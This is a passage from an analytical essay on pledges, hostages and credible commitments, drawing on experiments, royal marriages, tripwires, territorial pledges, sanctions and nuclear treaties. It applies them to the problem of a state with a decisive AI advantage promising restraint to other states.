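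Other ways of changing incentives have worked less well. Bracht and Feltovich describe an experiment by Andreoni and Varian in which players could offer to pay each other for cooperating. Even when the offer was large enough to make cooperation the better choice, only about 70 per cent cooperated.

Allocators passed up the large pledge nearly a quarter of the time, although an honest player lost nothing by posting it. Passing it up was a mistake even for a selfish player. Based on the published counts, allocators who posted 6 earned an average of about 3.6 units a round, compared with 1.1 for those who posted 3 and 0.8 for those who posted nothing.

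### Pledges that are too small

The model does not predict the effect of the small pledge. In sessions where allocators could post at most 3, the pledge raised trust from 40 to 59 per cent, but allocators who posted it were no more honest than those who had no pledge to give. Investors who trusted them gave up 2 units and got back about 1.6 on average. Bracht and Feltovich also found that honesty in these sessions fell from about 50 per cent to zero over the ten rounds. Investors became more cautious as they learned, but some were still trusting at the end.

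This is a bad sign for promises that can be broken only once. The investors had ten rounds to learn that the small pledge was worthless as security, but a state that gives up frontier AI in return for an inadequate pledge may have no chance to correct its mistake.

The same pledge of 3 attracted much less trust when a pledge of 6 was possible. Part of the drop can't be a judgement about the allocator's intentions, because trust also fell, from 59 to 32 per cent, when the computer chose the amount. Perhaps investors compared the small pledge with the larger ones they had seen in other rounds. When the allocator chose the amount himself, they may also have held it against him that he offered less than he could.

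Economists sometimes worry that a weak incentive is worse than none because it replaces goodwill with calculation, an effect they call crowding out. In the sessions with a maximum pledge of 3, the players achieved 35 per cent of the possible joint gains when allocators chose the amount and about 32 per cent when the computer did, compared with 40 per cent without pledges. Bracht and Feltovich consider this only weak evidence of crowding out, and the differences are small.

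### When a player could give a pledge and doesn't

A player who declines to give a pledge may be worse off than one who never had the option. Gautschi (2002), in *Trust and Exchange*, re-examined experiments in which the sociologist Chris Snijders put trust games to 208 students in Groningen and Amsterdam. Each student played five games without pledges and then five in which the other player could post one. Snijders asked the students what they would do if the other player did not post the pledge. The payoffs were then the same as in a game without pledges, so the model predicts the same choice, but Gautschi estimates that the probability of trusting fell from about 13 per cent to 3 per cent.

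The students also trusted less when they themselves had more to lose. According to the model, they should have considered the other player's temptation instead, because that decides whether he will cheat. But neither the size of that temptation nor the size of the pledge he had declined to give made a measurable difference to their trust.

Gautschi found a similar pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma that Mlicki, Raub and Weesie ran at Utrecht, where cooperation fell from six of 23 players to two after neither side posted a pledge. This is weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and the other player, secretly a computer program, had already cheated in the previous game. An experiment by the economist James Andreoni, which Bracht and Feltovich summarise, is more convincing. Sellers could promise a refund to dissatisfied buyers, and buyers trusted sellers least when the sellers could have offered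 the refund but chose not to.

For governments, this would mean that if an AI leader could plausibly hand something over but refuses, other states may trust it less than if nobody had publicly raised the idea. The students inferred bad faith from a refusal, but a government may refuse for other reasons, such as a well-founded fear of expropriation.

In the full Utrecht experiment, with 216 students, charging a fee for posting a pledge made players much less willing to post one. Players reliably exchanged pledges and cooperated only when posting one was the safest choice even if the other player behaved as badly as possible. It was not enough that mutual pledges were a rational outcome of the game. In the version Gautschi describes, posting a pledge was not safe. If both players cheated, each earned 4, but a player who alone posted a pledge and then cooperated could end up with 2. An AI leader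 that has to give a pledge before it receives anything may hesitate for the same reason.

### Kindness and small steps

People also honor trust when they have given no pledge. Gautschi reports an experiment by Snijders and Gideon Keren in which 31 students had to say whether they would split a sum evenly with a stranger or keep most of it, and 11 chose the even split. Another 34 students faced the same choice after the stranger had turned down a safe payment in order to trust them, and 25 chose the even split. The difference is large, although the students received a flat fee for taking part, so generosity cost them little.

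Raub suggests that a pledge may benefit from the same tendency. The holder may see it as a kindness and respond with trust, and the giver may want to live up to the good intentions he has shown. Even pledges too small to bind anyone could then have some effect, which would help explain why Bracht and Feltovich's investors trusted the pledge of 3. But the allocators' honesty did not last, and a government whose leaders change every few years has even less reason to feel bound by an old gesture.

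A more useful finding is that players cooperated more when they could give pledges in steps. *Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2017) reports an experiment in which players could make themselves easier for the other player to punish. In one version they chose their vulnerability once, without conditions, and in the other they increased it step by step and could make each step depend on what the other player did. Players learned to cooperate only when they had one of these options. Those who wanted cooperation made themselves more vulnerable in the gradual version than in the one-time version. This supports Schelling's advice to divide a large promise into small instalments, though doing so still doesn't protect against a single decisive breach.

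### What the laboratory takes for granted

In Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, a computer detected every breach, carried out every forfeit and returned every honest player's pledge (q = 1 and e = 0 in the notation of the theory section). Historical holders often failed to do one or more of these things. The allocator also could not steal the escrow back, and his temptation was still 4 in the last round. So the experiment shows that people respond sensibly to a sufficient pledge when custody and enforcement are perfect, but not how to achieve such custody and enforcement.

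The stakes were also small, with players earning about £10 for a session of 30 to 45 minutes. Larger sums might make people calculate more carefully, which would make the model fit better, but could also tempt those who are honest about small amounts.

One experiment comes closer to the problem of very unequal parties. In the "peasant–dictator game", as Bracht and Feltovich describe it, a peasant decides how much to invest and a dictator then decides how much of the proceeds to take. When Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters let some dictators fix their tax rate first, both the peasants and the dictators earned much more. So even a player with complete power over the other can gain by giving some of it up. But the dictator was bound by the experiment's rules, whereas a state with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to change the rules after the other party had invested.

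### Pledges at work

Pledges can also be tested outside the laboratory in employment, where employers and employees make each other promises that last for decades. In *Long-Term Employment Relationships by Credible Commitments* (2000), the sociologists Martin Abraham and Bernhard Prosch examined the optical company Carl Zeiss in Jena, Germany. The physicist Ernst Abbe had transferred the company to a foundation, whose 1896 statute gave workers legal claims to benefits such as pensions and compensation for dismissal.

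Both can be read as pledges. The company loses money if it dismisses a worker without good cause, and a worker who leaves early gives up some of the benefits of a long career. Neither has to hand over anything the other could steal. Abbe also put the promises in a statute that later managers could not easily change, which partly addresses the problem of well-meaning leaders having less well-meaning successors.

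A single company can't show how much the pledges contributed. Zeiss's workers were skilled in a specialised trade and had other reasons to stay, and good wages alone might have kept them. The comparison with states is also limited because the workers could sue.

### Royal relatives and war

The nearest thing to a large statistical test of pledges between states is a study of royal marriages. European rulers sent their children to live in foreign courts, often to secure a peace, and a child abroad could in effect be a hostage, as the Scottish princesses in England perhaps were. In *A Network of Thrones*, the economists Benzell and Cooke (2021) combined royal family trees with records of wars between Europe's Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918 to test whether rulers linked by living relatives were less likely to fight each other.

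Benzell and Cooke's main analysis has 87,241 observations, each a pair of monarchies in one year. They made many judgements in assembling the data, which they describe in an appendix. They had to decide which states were independent. Of the hundreds of members of the Holy Roman Empire, they counted only Austria and the electors, the princes who chose the emperor. The Dutch Republic had no king, so they treated its leading nobleman as one. They started their war data from a 1942 list by the political scientist Quincy Wright, then corrected its errors and worked out who fought whom and when each state left a war.

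A simple comparison finds no consistent relationship between family ties and war. Marriages may have done nothing to prevent war, or rulers may have arranged them with the neighbours they were most likely to fight. In the second case, rulers linked by marriage would have been more likely to fight to begin with, and the simple comparison could miss a real benefit.

Benzell and Cooke avoided this problem by looking at how ties ended. When a relative who connected two rulers died of illness, old age or childbirth, the tie weakened or broke for reasons unrelated to politics. They excluded assassinations and other deaths that might have had political causes. If family ties prevented war, wars should have become more common after the deaths they studied.

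*Family ties* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that when two rulers were connected only by their children's marriage to each other, losing that connection raised the annual chance of war between them by 9.5 percentage points. If the effect lasted at that size for a decade, it would add about one year of war. In an earlier draft, Benzell and Cooke found that the deaths of relatives who linked two rulers weakened their connection and increased their risk of war for about ten years.

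The draft finds no such effect when a ruler lost a close relative who did not connect him to the other ruler, so grief or disorder at court can't explain the result. This comparison does less to rule out the possibility that the loss of the whole marriage bargain, rather than the loss of the relative, caused the wars. Royal marriages came with dowries, inheritance rights and political obligations, and some of these may have lapsed when the husband or wife died.

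Blood ties seem to have had the opposite effect. Rulers who shared a grandparent were, if anything, more likely to fight, probably because both might have a claim to the same throne. The evidence for this is only suggestive.

### How much of the decline in war did kinship explain?

The share of European monarchs with family ties to one another tripled over the period, and war became less than half as common after 1800. Benzell and Cooke calculate in their 2018 draft that growing kinship can explain 48 per cent of the decline in war. The AEA summary of the published paper puts the figure at nearly half.

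This figure is less certain than the effect of the deaths. It rests on the assumption that a family tie did as much to prevent war in the nineteenth century as in the rest of the period, yet kings were losing the power to decide on war, and with it the ability to prevent one for a daughter's sake. Benzell and Cooke cite an index of limits on royal power in which 11 of 16 monarchs had unlimited authority in 1816, but only two still did by 1900. In 1914 the British king and the German emperor were first cousins, and their countries fought for four years. Kinship may well have contributed to the long peace, but trade, the balance of power and the memory of Napoleon's wars also changed over the same period.

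### Hostages or messengers?

A princess at a foreign court might have prevented war because her father feared for her safety, or because she wrote home, explained each side's position to the other and arranged talks. Her death would have made war more likely in either case, so we can't tell from the deaths alone which explanation is right.

Benzell and Cooke favour the idea that relatives passed information between rulers, which made agreements easier to reach. They cite the historian Paula Fichtner's work on the letters of the Habsburgs, the family that ruled Austria and later Spain. Catherine, a Habsburg who married the king of Poland, regularly reported to her father on her husband's dealings with Muscovy. The AEA summary lists hostage, representative and spy as a princess's possible roles, and leaves open which mattered most. Family ties may also have encouraged trade.

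The two explanations make different predictions. If the princess was a hostage, her presence should have restrained her father more than her husband's family, and the effect should have depended on where she lived and how badly her hosts could treat her. If she was a messenger, she should have helped both sides, most of all when they had few other ways to communicate. Benzell and Cooke mainly measure how closely two rulers were connected, which is the same in both directions. A study that recorded who lived at whose court and who attacked first might distinguish between the explanations.

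The best substitute for a hostage depends on how hostages worked. A pledge of money or equipment could replace a hostage whose value lay in what the giver would lose, but it can't provide information as a hostage's letters could. If relatives mainly prevented wars that began in misunderstanding, embassies and inspections would be better substitutes. They wouldn't solve a commitment problem, though, because that can arise without any misunderstanding.

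The study also provides little evidence about very unequal states. The 9.5 points are an average over many pairs of monarchies, so they don't show whether a relative abroad restrained a strong ruler who could have conquered a weak neighbour. The rulers in the data also belonged to a small class of families that expected to marry, inherit from and negotiate with one another for generations. An AI leader with a decisive strategic advantage would not need the forgoing state in this way.

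### Soldiers as tripwires

A relative abroad could also pull a ruler into a war. In 1619 the rebellious nobles of Bohemia chose Frederick V of the Palatinate, a German prince, as their king in defiance of the Habsburgs. His father-in-law was king of England and his wife's uncle was king of Denmark, and both countries eventually went to war. Benzell and Cooke suggest that such connections helped turn a local revolt into the Thirty Years' War.

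Governments sometimes station soldiers abroad to produce this effect. A tripwire force is too small to stop an invasion, but an invader would have to kill some of its members, and their deaths are supposed to bring their own state into the war. Schelling made the classic argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966), using the example of the Western garrison in Berlin. Its few thousand soldiers, surrounded by Soviet forces, could not have held the city, but their deaths in an attack would have made it very hard for the American government to stay out.

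These soldiers resemble hostages but are not quite a pledge, because the attacker kills them before their government has decided whether to keep its promise to fight. A hostage is lost because his own side has already broken its promise. If the government does nothing after the soldiers die, its further losses are political: angry voters, frightened allies and a reputation for weakness. A tripwire therefore works only if leaving the deaths unanswered would be worse for the government than going to war.

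The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that small forces deter attacks. A token force does little to change the local military balance, so an attacker who expects to win quickly can take what it wants and leave the other side to decide whether to start a long war to get it back. A government may also choose not to fight over the deaths of a few of its soldiers. They conclude that to deter an attack, a force needs to be large enough to affect the fighting.

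Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, in *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), tested the role of public opinion in Schelling's argument. They asked Americans about hypothetical attacks abroad and varied whether American troops had died. The deaths had, at most, a weak effect on support for going to war. This counts against the theory, because public anger is supposed to be one of the main pressures that commit a president to fight. The evidence isn't decisive, because people may react differently to real deaths than to imaginary ones, and presidents may respond to allies and generals more than to polls.

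Real deaths have had mixed effects. In 1983 a bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, and the United States withdrew its force from the city within months. In 1994 soldiers in Rwanda murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium pulled its troops out. Both cases show that deaths can persuade a government to leave, although neither force was deployed as a tripwire in Schelling's sense. In 1982 a small British garrison failed to deter Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands, and Britain went to war even though the invasion had killed none of the defenders.

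The Soviet Union never attacked West Berlin, and defenders of tripwires can cite this in reply. But the United States also had nuclear weapons and a large army in West Germany, and nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done without the garrison.

Later work has mostly favoured larger forces. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Trivial Tripwires?* (2022), argue that allies want a protector to be able as well as willing to fight, so a token force reassures them less than a capable one. NATO governments seem to have reached a similar view. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they agreed to be ready to expand their battalion-sized groups in eastern Europe to brigades, and Germany promised to base a brigade permanently in Lithuania.

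The larger difficulty for a forgoing state is that a tripwire secures a promise to defend it against somebody else. An AI leader could make such a promise more believable by stationing soldiers or engineers on its territory. They would provide much less security against the leader itself, which could call them home before breaking its word, as the Samians recovered their hostages before breaking with Athens. If the forgoing state stopped these people from leaving, it would be taking hostages.

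## Cases in which states pledged territory, money or their own safety

A government can withdraw its soldiers from an ally's territory more easily than it can take back a town with a foreign garrison in it. European states pledged towns long before they stopped giving hostages, and later governments used money, trade and sanctions in similar ways. These pledges worked best for debts, which end once they are paid.

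### Dutch towns in English hands, 1585–1616

In August 1585 Dutch rebels were losing ground to Spain, and Elizabeth I of England agreed in the Treaty of Nonsuch to send them 5,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry. They promised to repay her once they had peace. As security they gave her the ports of Flushing and Brill and the castle of Rammekens, which commanded the mouths of important Dutch waterways. Her governors were to hold these places "until she shall be completely repaid", as quoted by the History Learning Site. Under a document of September 1585 listed in British History Online's *Treaty Papers*, the Dutch were to deliver the towns before she sent the army.

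England, as the lender, therefore held the pledged territory with its own soldiers. If the Dutch failed to pay, England could keep the territory by leaving the soldiers there, which would require no new decision and cause no scandal.

The Dutch ran a serious risk of expropriation, because the ports were valuable to England and even more so to Spain. When James I made peace with Spain in 1604, the Spanish asked for them. He answered in article VII of the treaty, printed in English as *Articles of Peace, Intercourse, and Commerce*, that his honour bound him to return the towns only to those who had pledged them. But he also promised there to set the Dutch a time limit for accepting fair peace terms with Spain. If they refused, he would consider himself free of the old agreements and dispose of the towns as he judged "just, and honourable". The Dutch had pledged the towns for a debt, and James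 was now threatening to keep them over something else. He never did so, perhaps because Spanish control of Flushing would have endangered England too. But article VIII forbade his garrisons to help the Dutch against Spain, which left the Dutch with neutral troops in two of their own ports.

By 1615 James was short of money and did not want to ask Parliament for it. He claimed that the Dutch still owed £600,000. They were paying £40,000 a year, which barely covered the cost of the garrisons, so the pledge earned him almost nothing. The Dutch leader, Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, waited for the English to raise the subject and then had his ambassador offer £250,000 to settle everything. According to *De opkomst van de Nederlandsche Republiek*, a Dutch translation of the historian John Lothrop Motley, the ambassador was to pretend that £50,000 of this went beyond his instructions. James accepted,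 and the English left in June 1616. (Some accounts put the final price nearer £213,000.)

The pledge worked fairly well for both sides, since England recovered part of its loan and the Dutch recovered their towns. But James gave up more than half of what he was owed, even though the Dutch had not defaulted. A holder that needs cash may return a pledge for less than the debt it secures, and the giver can wait until the holder is short of money.

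### France under occupation, 1871–1873

After defeating France in 1871, Germany imposed an indemnity of five billion francs and kept troops in a large part of northern and eastern France as security until the French had paid. It also annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine outright, so these were not part of the pledge.

Germany withdrew its troops in stages as France paid. After the first two billion francs, German troops were to hold only six eastern departments and the fortress of Belfort, with no more than 50,000 men. Under an agreement of June 1872, they left two of the six, Marne and Haute-Marne, after a further half-billion. In the summer of 1873 they evacuated the rest except for Verdun, which they kept until the last payment. France paid for the troops' upkeep throughout. The preliminary peace also allowed France to offer a financial guarantee in place of the territory, if Germany found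 it sufficient.

These stages protected both sides. Germany always held some territory while France still owed money, and if the Germans had stayed on after one instalment, France could have withheld the next. The arrangement fits Schelling's advice about small steps, which was easy to apply here because the debt could be divided.

France finished paying in September 1873, about six months early, and the last German troops left that month. It had raised the money through two very large bond issues. In the second, investors offered more than ten times what the government asked for. It is hard to tell whether the occupation made France pay, since a default would also have ruined its credit and could have brought the German army back. But fear of a new war doesn't explain why France paid early, borrowing at about 6 per cent to clear a debt on which Germany charged 5. That made sense mainly as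 a way to get the soldiers out.

The German occupation of France secured only a payment. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hoped that so large a sum would keep France peaceful, but France introduced conscription and rebuilt its army. After the occupation ended in September 1873, Germany held nothing that France would lose by rearming.

The victors of the First World War tried to secure a longer promise by the same method. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied troops would occupy the German Rhineland for fifteen years, leaving in stages, as a guarantee that Germany would carry out the treaty. Germany also had to keep its own army out of the region permanently, an obligation that would outlast the occupation securing it. The last Allied troops left in 1930, five years early, and in March 1936 Germany sent its soldiers in. Even on the original timetable, the occupation would have ended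 more than a year before that.

### Russia's reserves in Europe

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the G7 countries froze about €260 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. About €210 billion of it is in the EU, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026), mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. (The assets in Xinhua's headline belonged to Russian investors, who have recovered most of theirs by other routes. The central bank's reserves are still frozen.)

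Euroclear held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). In November its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, put the figure at about €185 billion, more than 80 per cent of Euroclear's balance sheet, as Moscow 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026) reports. The larger figure probably includes private Russian money. Euroclear reinvests the cash from maturing bonds, and Moscow 24's *Euroclear получил 3,6 млрд евро от замороженных российских активов* (2026) puts its latest earnings from the assets at €3.6 billion, 6 per cent less than a year before. The EU has used such proceeds to support Ukraine.

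Russia has therefore lost the use of the money but still legally owns it. In December 2025 EU governments made the freeze indefinite. They could not agree to use the assets to back a loan to Ukraine, and borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. Vedomosti's *Урбен* (2026) reports Urbain's warning that transferring the assets to the EU or another mechanism could bankrupt Euroclear. This is presumably because Euroclear would still owe the money to the Bank of Russia after the transfer.

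The Bank of Russia is trying to recover its money through the courts. Kommersant's *Echos* (2026) reports that the bank sued Euroclear in Moscow in 2025 for about €200 billion. In July 2026 the EU amended its sanctions rules so that European courts can bar claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU. The bank accuses Euroclear of colluding with EU institutions over that change, and has asked a Brussels court to order the seizure of Euroclear's records of its contacts with them.

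Russia's reserves in Europe did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had not pledged them as security. It kept money there because that was convenient for trade and for supporting the rouble, and it had made no agreement to forfeit the money if it attacked Ukraine. In the model's terms, the assets were valuable to the giver and securely in the holder's hands, but the giver had little reason to expect to lose them.

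Russia had some warning that its reserves could be frozen. After the West imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, it cut the share of its reserves in dollars to about a sixth by 2021, but kept about a third in euros. It seems to have feared an American freeze more than a European one. In March 2022 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined this one. He had good reason to claim surprise whether or not he felt it, but where Russia kept its reserves suggests that he meant it. A clear warning might still have failed to prevent the invasion, since a ruler who wants to control Ukraine badly enough may accept the loss of about half his country's reserves. We can't tell from one case whether the reserves failed to deter Russia because it didn't expect to lose them or because it wanted Ukraine more.

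The freeze may also make such leverage scarcer, because a government that might one day quarrel with Europe or the United States now has a reason to keep its reserves elsewhere, or to buy gold and store it at home. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade. *Gold as International Reserves* (2023), by Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell, links moves into gold partly to financial sanctions by the countries that issue the main reserve currencies. Inflation and a rising gold price also made gold attractive, and the dollar and the euro still dominate the world's reserves, so the shift is easy to exaggerate. But it affects the states that a holder would most like to restrain. A state that deliberately pledged money would want written conditions for its return, because the freeze of 2022 showed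 how much discretion a holder can have without them.

### Economic hostages in trade

Countries that trade heavily with each other also have something to lose, even if neither deposits anything abroad. In *Reciprocity, Bilateralism, and Economic "Hostages"* (1986), the economists Beth Yarbrough and Robert Yarbrough used the theory of hostages to explain trade agreements. No outside authority can force a government to keep its tariffs low, so an agreement holds only if each government expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Yarbrough and Yarbrough argued that reciprocity and deals between pairs of countries could make agreements enforceable, though many economists at the time regarded both as a retreat from free trade.

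Suppose one country expands its car industry to sell to a neighbour, and the neighbour expands its dairy farms to sell in return. If the first country puts a tariff on cheese, the second can put one on cars. The car factories stay in the first country, but the neighbour can make them worth much less, as with Williamson's two firms that supply each other.

Such hostages have worked between large economies. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed to win the following year. He lifted the steel tariffs in December, saying they had served their purpose. The EU had picked goods whose lost sales would hurt the person making the decision, much as Rome asked for the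 children of leading families as hostages.

The same method gave Antigua and Barbuda almost nothing after it won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling. Tariffs on American goods would have hurt its small economy far more than the United States, so WTO arbitrators instead allowed it to suspend protection of American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. The United States kept the restrictions. Trade can help two countries with economies of similar size keep their promises to each other, but a much larger economy can absorb the loss of whatever a small partner withholds.

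### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

In trade disputes a government still has to decide to retaliate. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was an attempt to remove most of that decision. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections, and in return the United Nations lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto new ones. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, therefore contained a snapback mechanism that worked the other way round. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, sets out the procedure:

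1. A party that thinks another is not performing takes the complaint to a Joint Commission of the parties, which has 15 days to settle it.
2. If the commission fails, the foreign ministers have another 15 days.
3. An Advisory Board can then give a non-binding opinion within 15 days, and the commission has five days to consider it.
4. If the complaining party is still dissatisfied, it can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
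5. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the relief from sanctions.
6. If it adopts none, all the sanctions in its earlier resolutions on Iran return.

Any one of the five permanent members can bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution in step 5. Iran pledged the sanctions relief itself, agreeing in advance that states with opposing interests could take it away.

The pledge secured only Iran's side of the agreement. In 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its own sanctions, and the mechanism imposed no penalty for this. Iran could respond only by reducing its own compliance, which it began to do about a year later.

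In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution named it as a participant and so gave it a fixed right to do this, whatever it had done about the agreement. Thirteen Council members replied that its notification was invalid, as Iran's foreign minister recalled in a later letter quoted by Iran International. Most governments then acted as if snapback had not been triggered.

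The 2025 attempt went further. The UN framework was due to expire on 18 October, and on 28 August France, Germany and Britain notified the Security Council that Iran was in breach. On 19 September a South Korean draft to keep sanctions relief in place got only four of the nine votes it needed, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria, according to *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote* (Mishra, 2025). A week later Russia and China proposed a delay and lost by nine votes to four, according to *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions ‘Snapback’ Deadline* (FDD, 2025). Neither proposal got enough votes to pass, so nobody had to use a veto. In the view of the three European governments and the UN Secretariat, the sanctions returned that weekend.

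Russia, China and Iran deny that this happened. Sedehi describes three arguments on their side:

- The Europeans did not negotiate in good faith. Iran had signed a new inspection agreement in Cairo on 9 September, and they went ahead anyway.
- They skipped steps. They began the dispute procedure in 2020, but the Joint Commission never met to consider it. The Europeans had themselves used this objection against Iran when it cut back its compliance.
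- They had failed to deliver the trade and finance that Iran was promised, and a party that has not kept an agreement should not be able to enforce it.

International courts have been reluctant to accept the third argument. The second is harder for the Europeans to answer, although the resolution's paragraph on snapback requires only the notification and the 30-day wait. *Snapback*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that they were fully entitled to use a right that Iran, Russia and China had all agreed to. That seems the better reading of the resolution's text, but no court has ruled on it, and the two permanent members that disagree, Russia and China, have been able to act on their own view.

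Russia's ambassador said the two sides would be living in "two parallel realities" (The National, 2025). The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from listing a company or even agreeing an agenda. By September 2026 it was paralysed, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). That month Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that monitors compliance, although 11 Security Council members voted for it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The United States then began to press for a new monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

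The threat of snapback probably had some effect, since Iran signed the Cairo agreement less than two weeks after the European notification, but snapback did not save the nuclear deal. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and further strikes followed in 2026. The drafters had made the legal decision automatic, but the penalty still depended on governments stopping ships and blocking payments, and those that rejected the decision had no reason to do so. An automatic penalty on an AI leader would face the same problem if it relied on other states to carry it out.

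### Populations as hostages

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union did not need to hand over hostages, because missiles could reach each side's people at home. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described the balance of terror as a huge modern version of the exchange of hostages. As long as each side could destroy the other's population in reply to an attack, the two had in effect agreed not to attack, with every citizen as security. He thought that enemies who distrusted each other and had no court to turn to might have no other way to make such an agreement.

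If one country could shelter its people or shoot down incoming missiles, it would be taking back the hostages it had given, and its rival would have reason to fear an attack. Schelling pointed out that weapons able to hit only cities can't disarm a rival, so they were less threatening in this respect than weapons able to destroy the rival's missiles.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to build a missile defence of its whole territory. The treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Each side thus agreed to leave nearly all its people exposed to the other's missiles. Each could also detect a breach early, because a national defence needs very large radars that take years to build and that satellites can photograph. American satellites found such a radar near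 Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in the 1980s. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and later dismantled it.

The United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other, but we can't be sure that holding each other's cities hostage was the reason, because there is no second Cold War without nuclear hostages to compare it with. It was also doubtful that either side would retaliate, since a leader whose cities had already been destroyed would gain nothing by destroying the enemy's. Both sides tried to make retaliation believable by putting missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike. Each could hardly count on the other's restraint when a mistake would be fatal, so even a modest chance of losing its own cities may be enough to deter a country from attacking.

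The treaty let either party leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missiles from smaller states, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Russia was then much weaker than the United States and could only protest. It announced that it would no longer be bound by START II, which would have required it to give up its land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

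American cities were still exposed, because the United States built only a few dozen long-range interceptors, far too few to stop an attack by Russia, which still had thousands of warheads. The bargain outlived the treaty because each side's exposure depended more on the other's missiles than on its own promise to limit defences. It would end if technology allowed one side to stop or disarm the other. In 2025 President Donald Trump announced a much larger defence, called Golden Dome, that is supposed to stop missiles from any country. It is doubtful that it can, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition have solved that problem or found a way round it.

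### The Budapest Memorandum, 1994

Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in return for promises backed by no territory, money or other pledge. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. In Budapest in December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council if it was attacked with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight.

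In the Budapest Memorandum, Russia pledged nothing that it would lose by invading Ukraine. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it, and the only body it named for seeking help was the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea, and when Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum promised, Russia did not attend. In 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

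Another part of the same settlement worked much better. In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a statement under which Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia would send fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations over the same period. Each side could see the other's deliveries and stop its own if they stopped. The exchange resembled the one France and Germany had arranged for the indemnity and the occupied departments. But nobody had found a way to divide a promise of lasting restraint into stages, and by 1996 Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

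It's less clear that Ukraine could have done better. Moscow still had operational control of the warheads, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to make them usable. If Ukraine had kept them, it would have lost Western aid and might have provoked the attack it feared. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should keep them anyway, because no other deterrent against Russia would be reliable. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the settlement, has defended it by arguing that a nuclear Ukraine would have been isolated. Pifer may well be right that keeping the weapons would have hurt Ukraine, but Russia's promise turned out to be worth as little as Mearsheimer expected.

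Ukraine's case is the closest of these to the position of a forgoing state. Ukraine gave up a dangerous technology, nuclear weapons, in stages that everyone could verify, in return for an open-ended promise of restraint from Russia, its stronger neighbour. Russia broke that promise about twenty years later.

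## Formal analysis of a promise by a state with a decisive AI advantage

Russia was already much stronger than Ukraine when it signed the Budapest Memorandum in 1994. A promise is even harder to secure when the state making it is about to become much more powerful, as an AI leader might be.

### Why a growing state struggles to make promises

War destroys some of what both sides want, so two governments that know each other's strength should be able to agree on a division that both prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why they sometimes can't. A state that expects to become stronger can keep its rival from attacking now only by promising it a good share in future. But the rival can foresee that the state, once stronger, will be able to insist on better terms for itself. If power is going to shift far enough and fast enough, the rival does better by fighting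 while it still has the advantage.

Suppose the growing state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 70 per cent chance next year, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. By fighting now, the rival can expect 60 per cent of what is left, which is 48 per cent of the original prize. If it waits, it will face a neighbour that could get 56 per cent by fighting and will accept nothing less, so the rival can keep at most 44 per cent. It therefore attacks, even though a fifth of the prize goes to waste. If the neighbour's chances were going to rise only to 60 per cent, the rival could keep up to 52 per cent by waiting, and there would be no war. For states that care about the long run, the condition for war is

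Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. With a fifth destroyed, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points.

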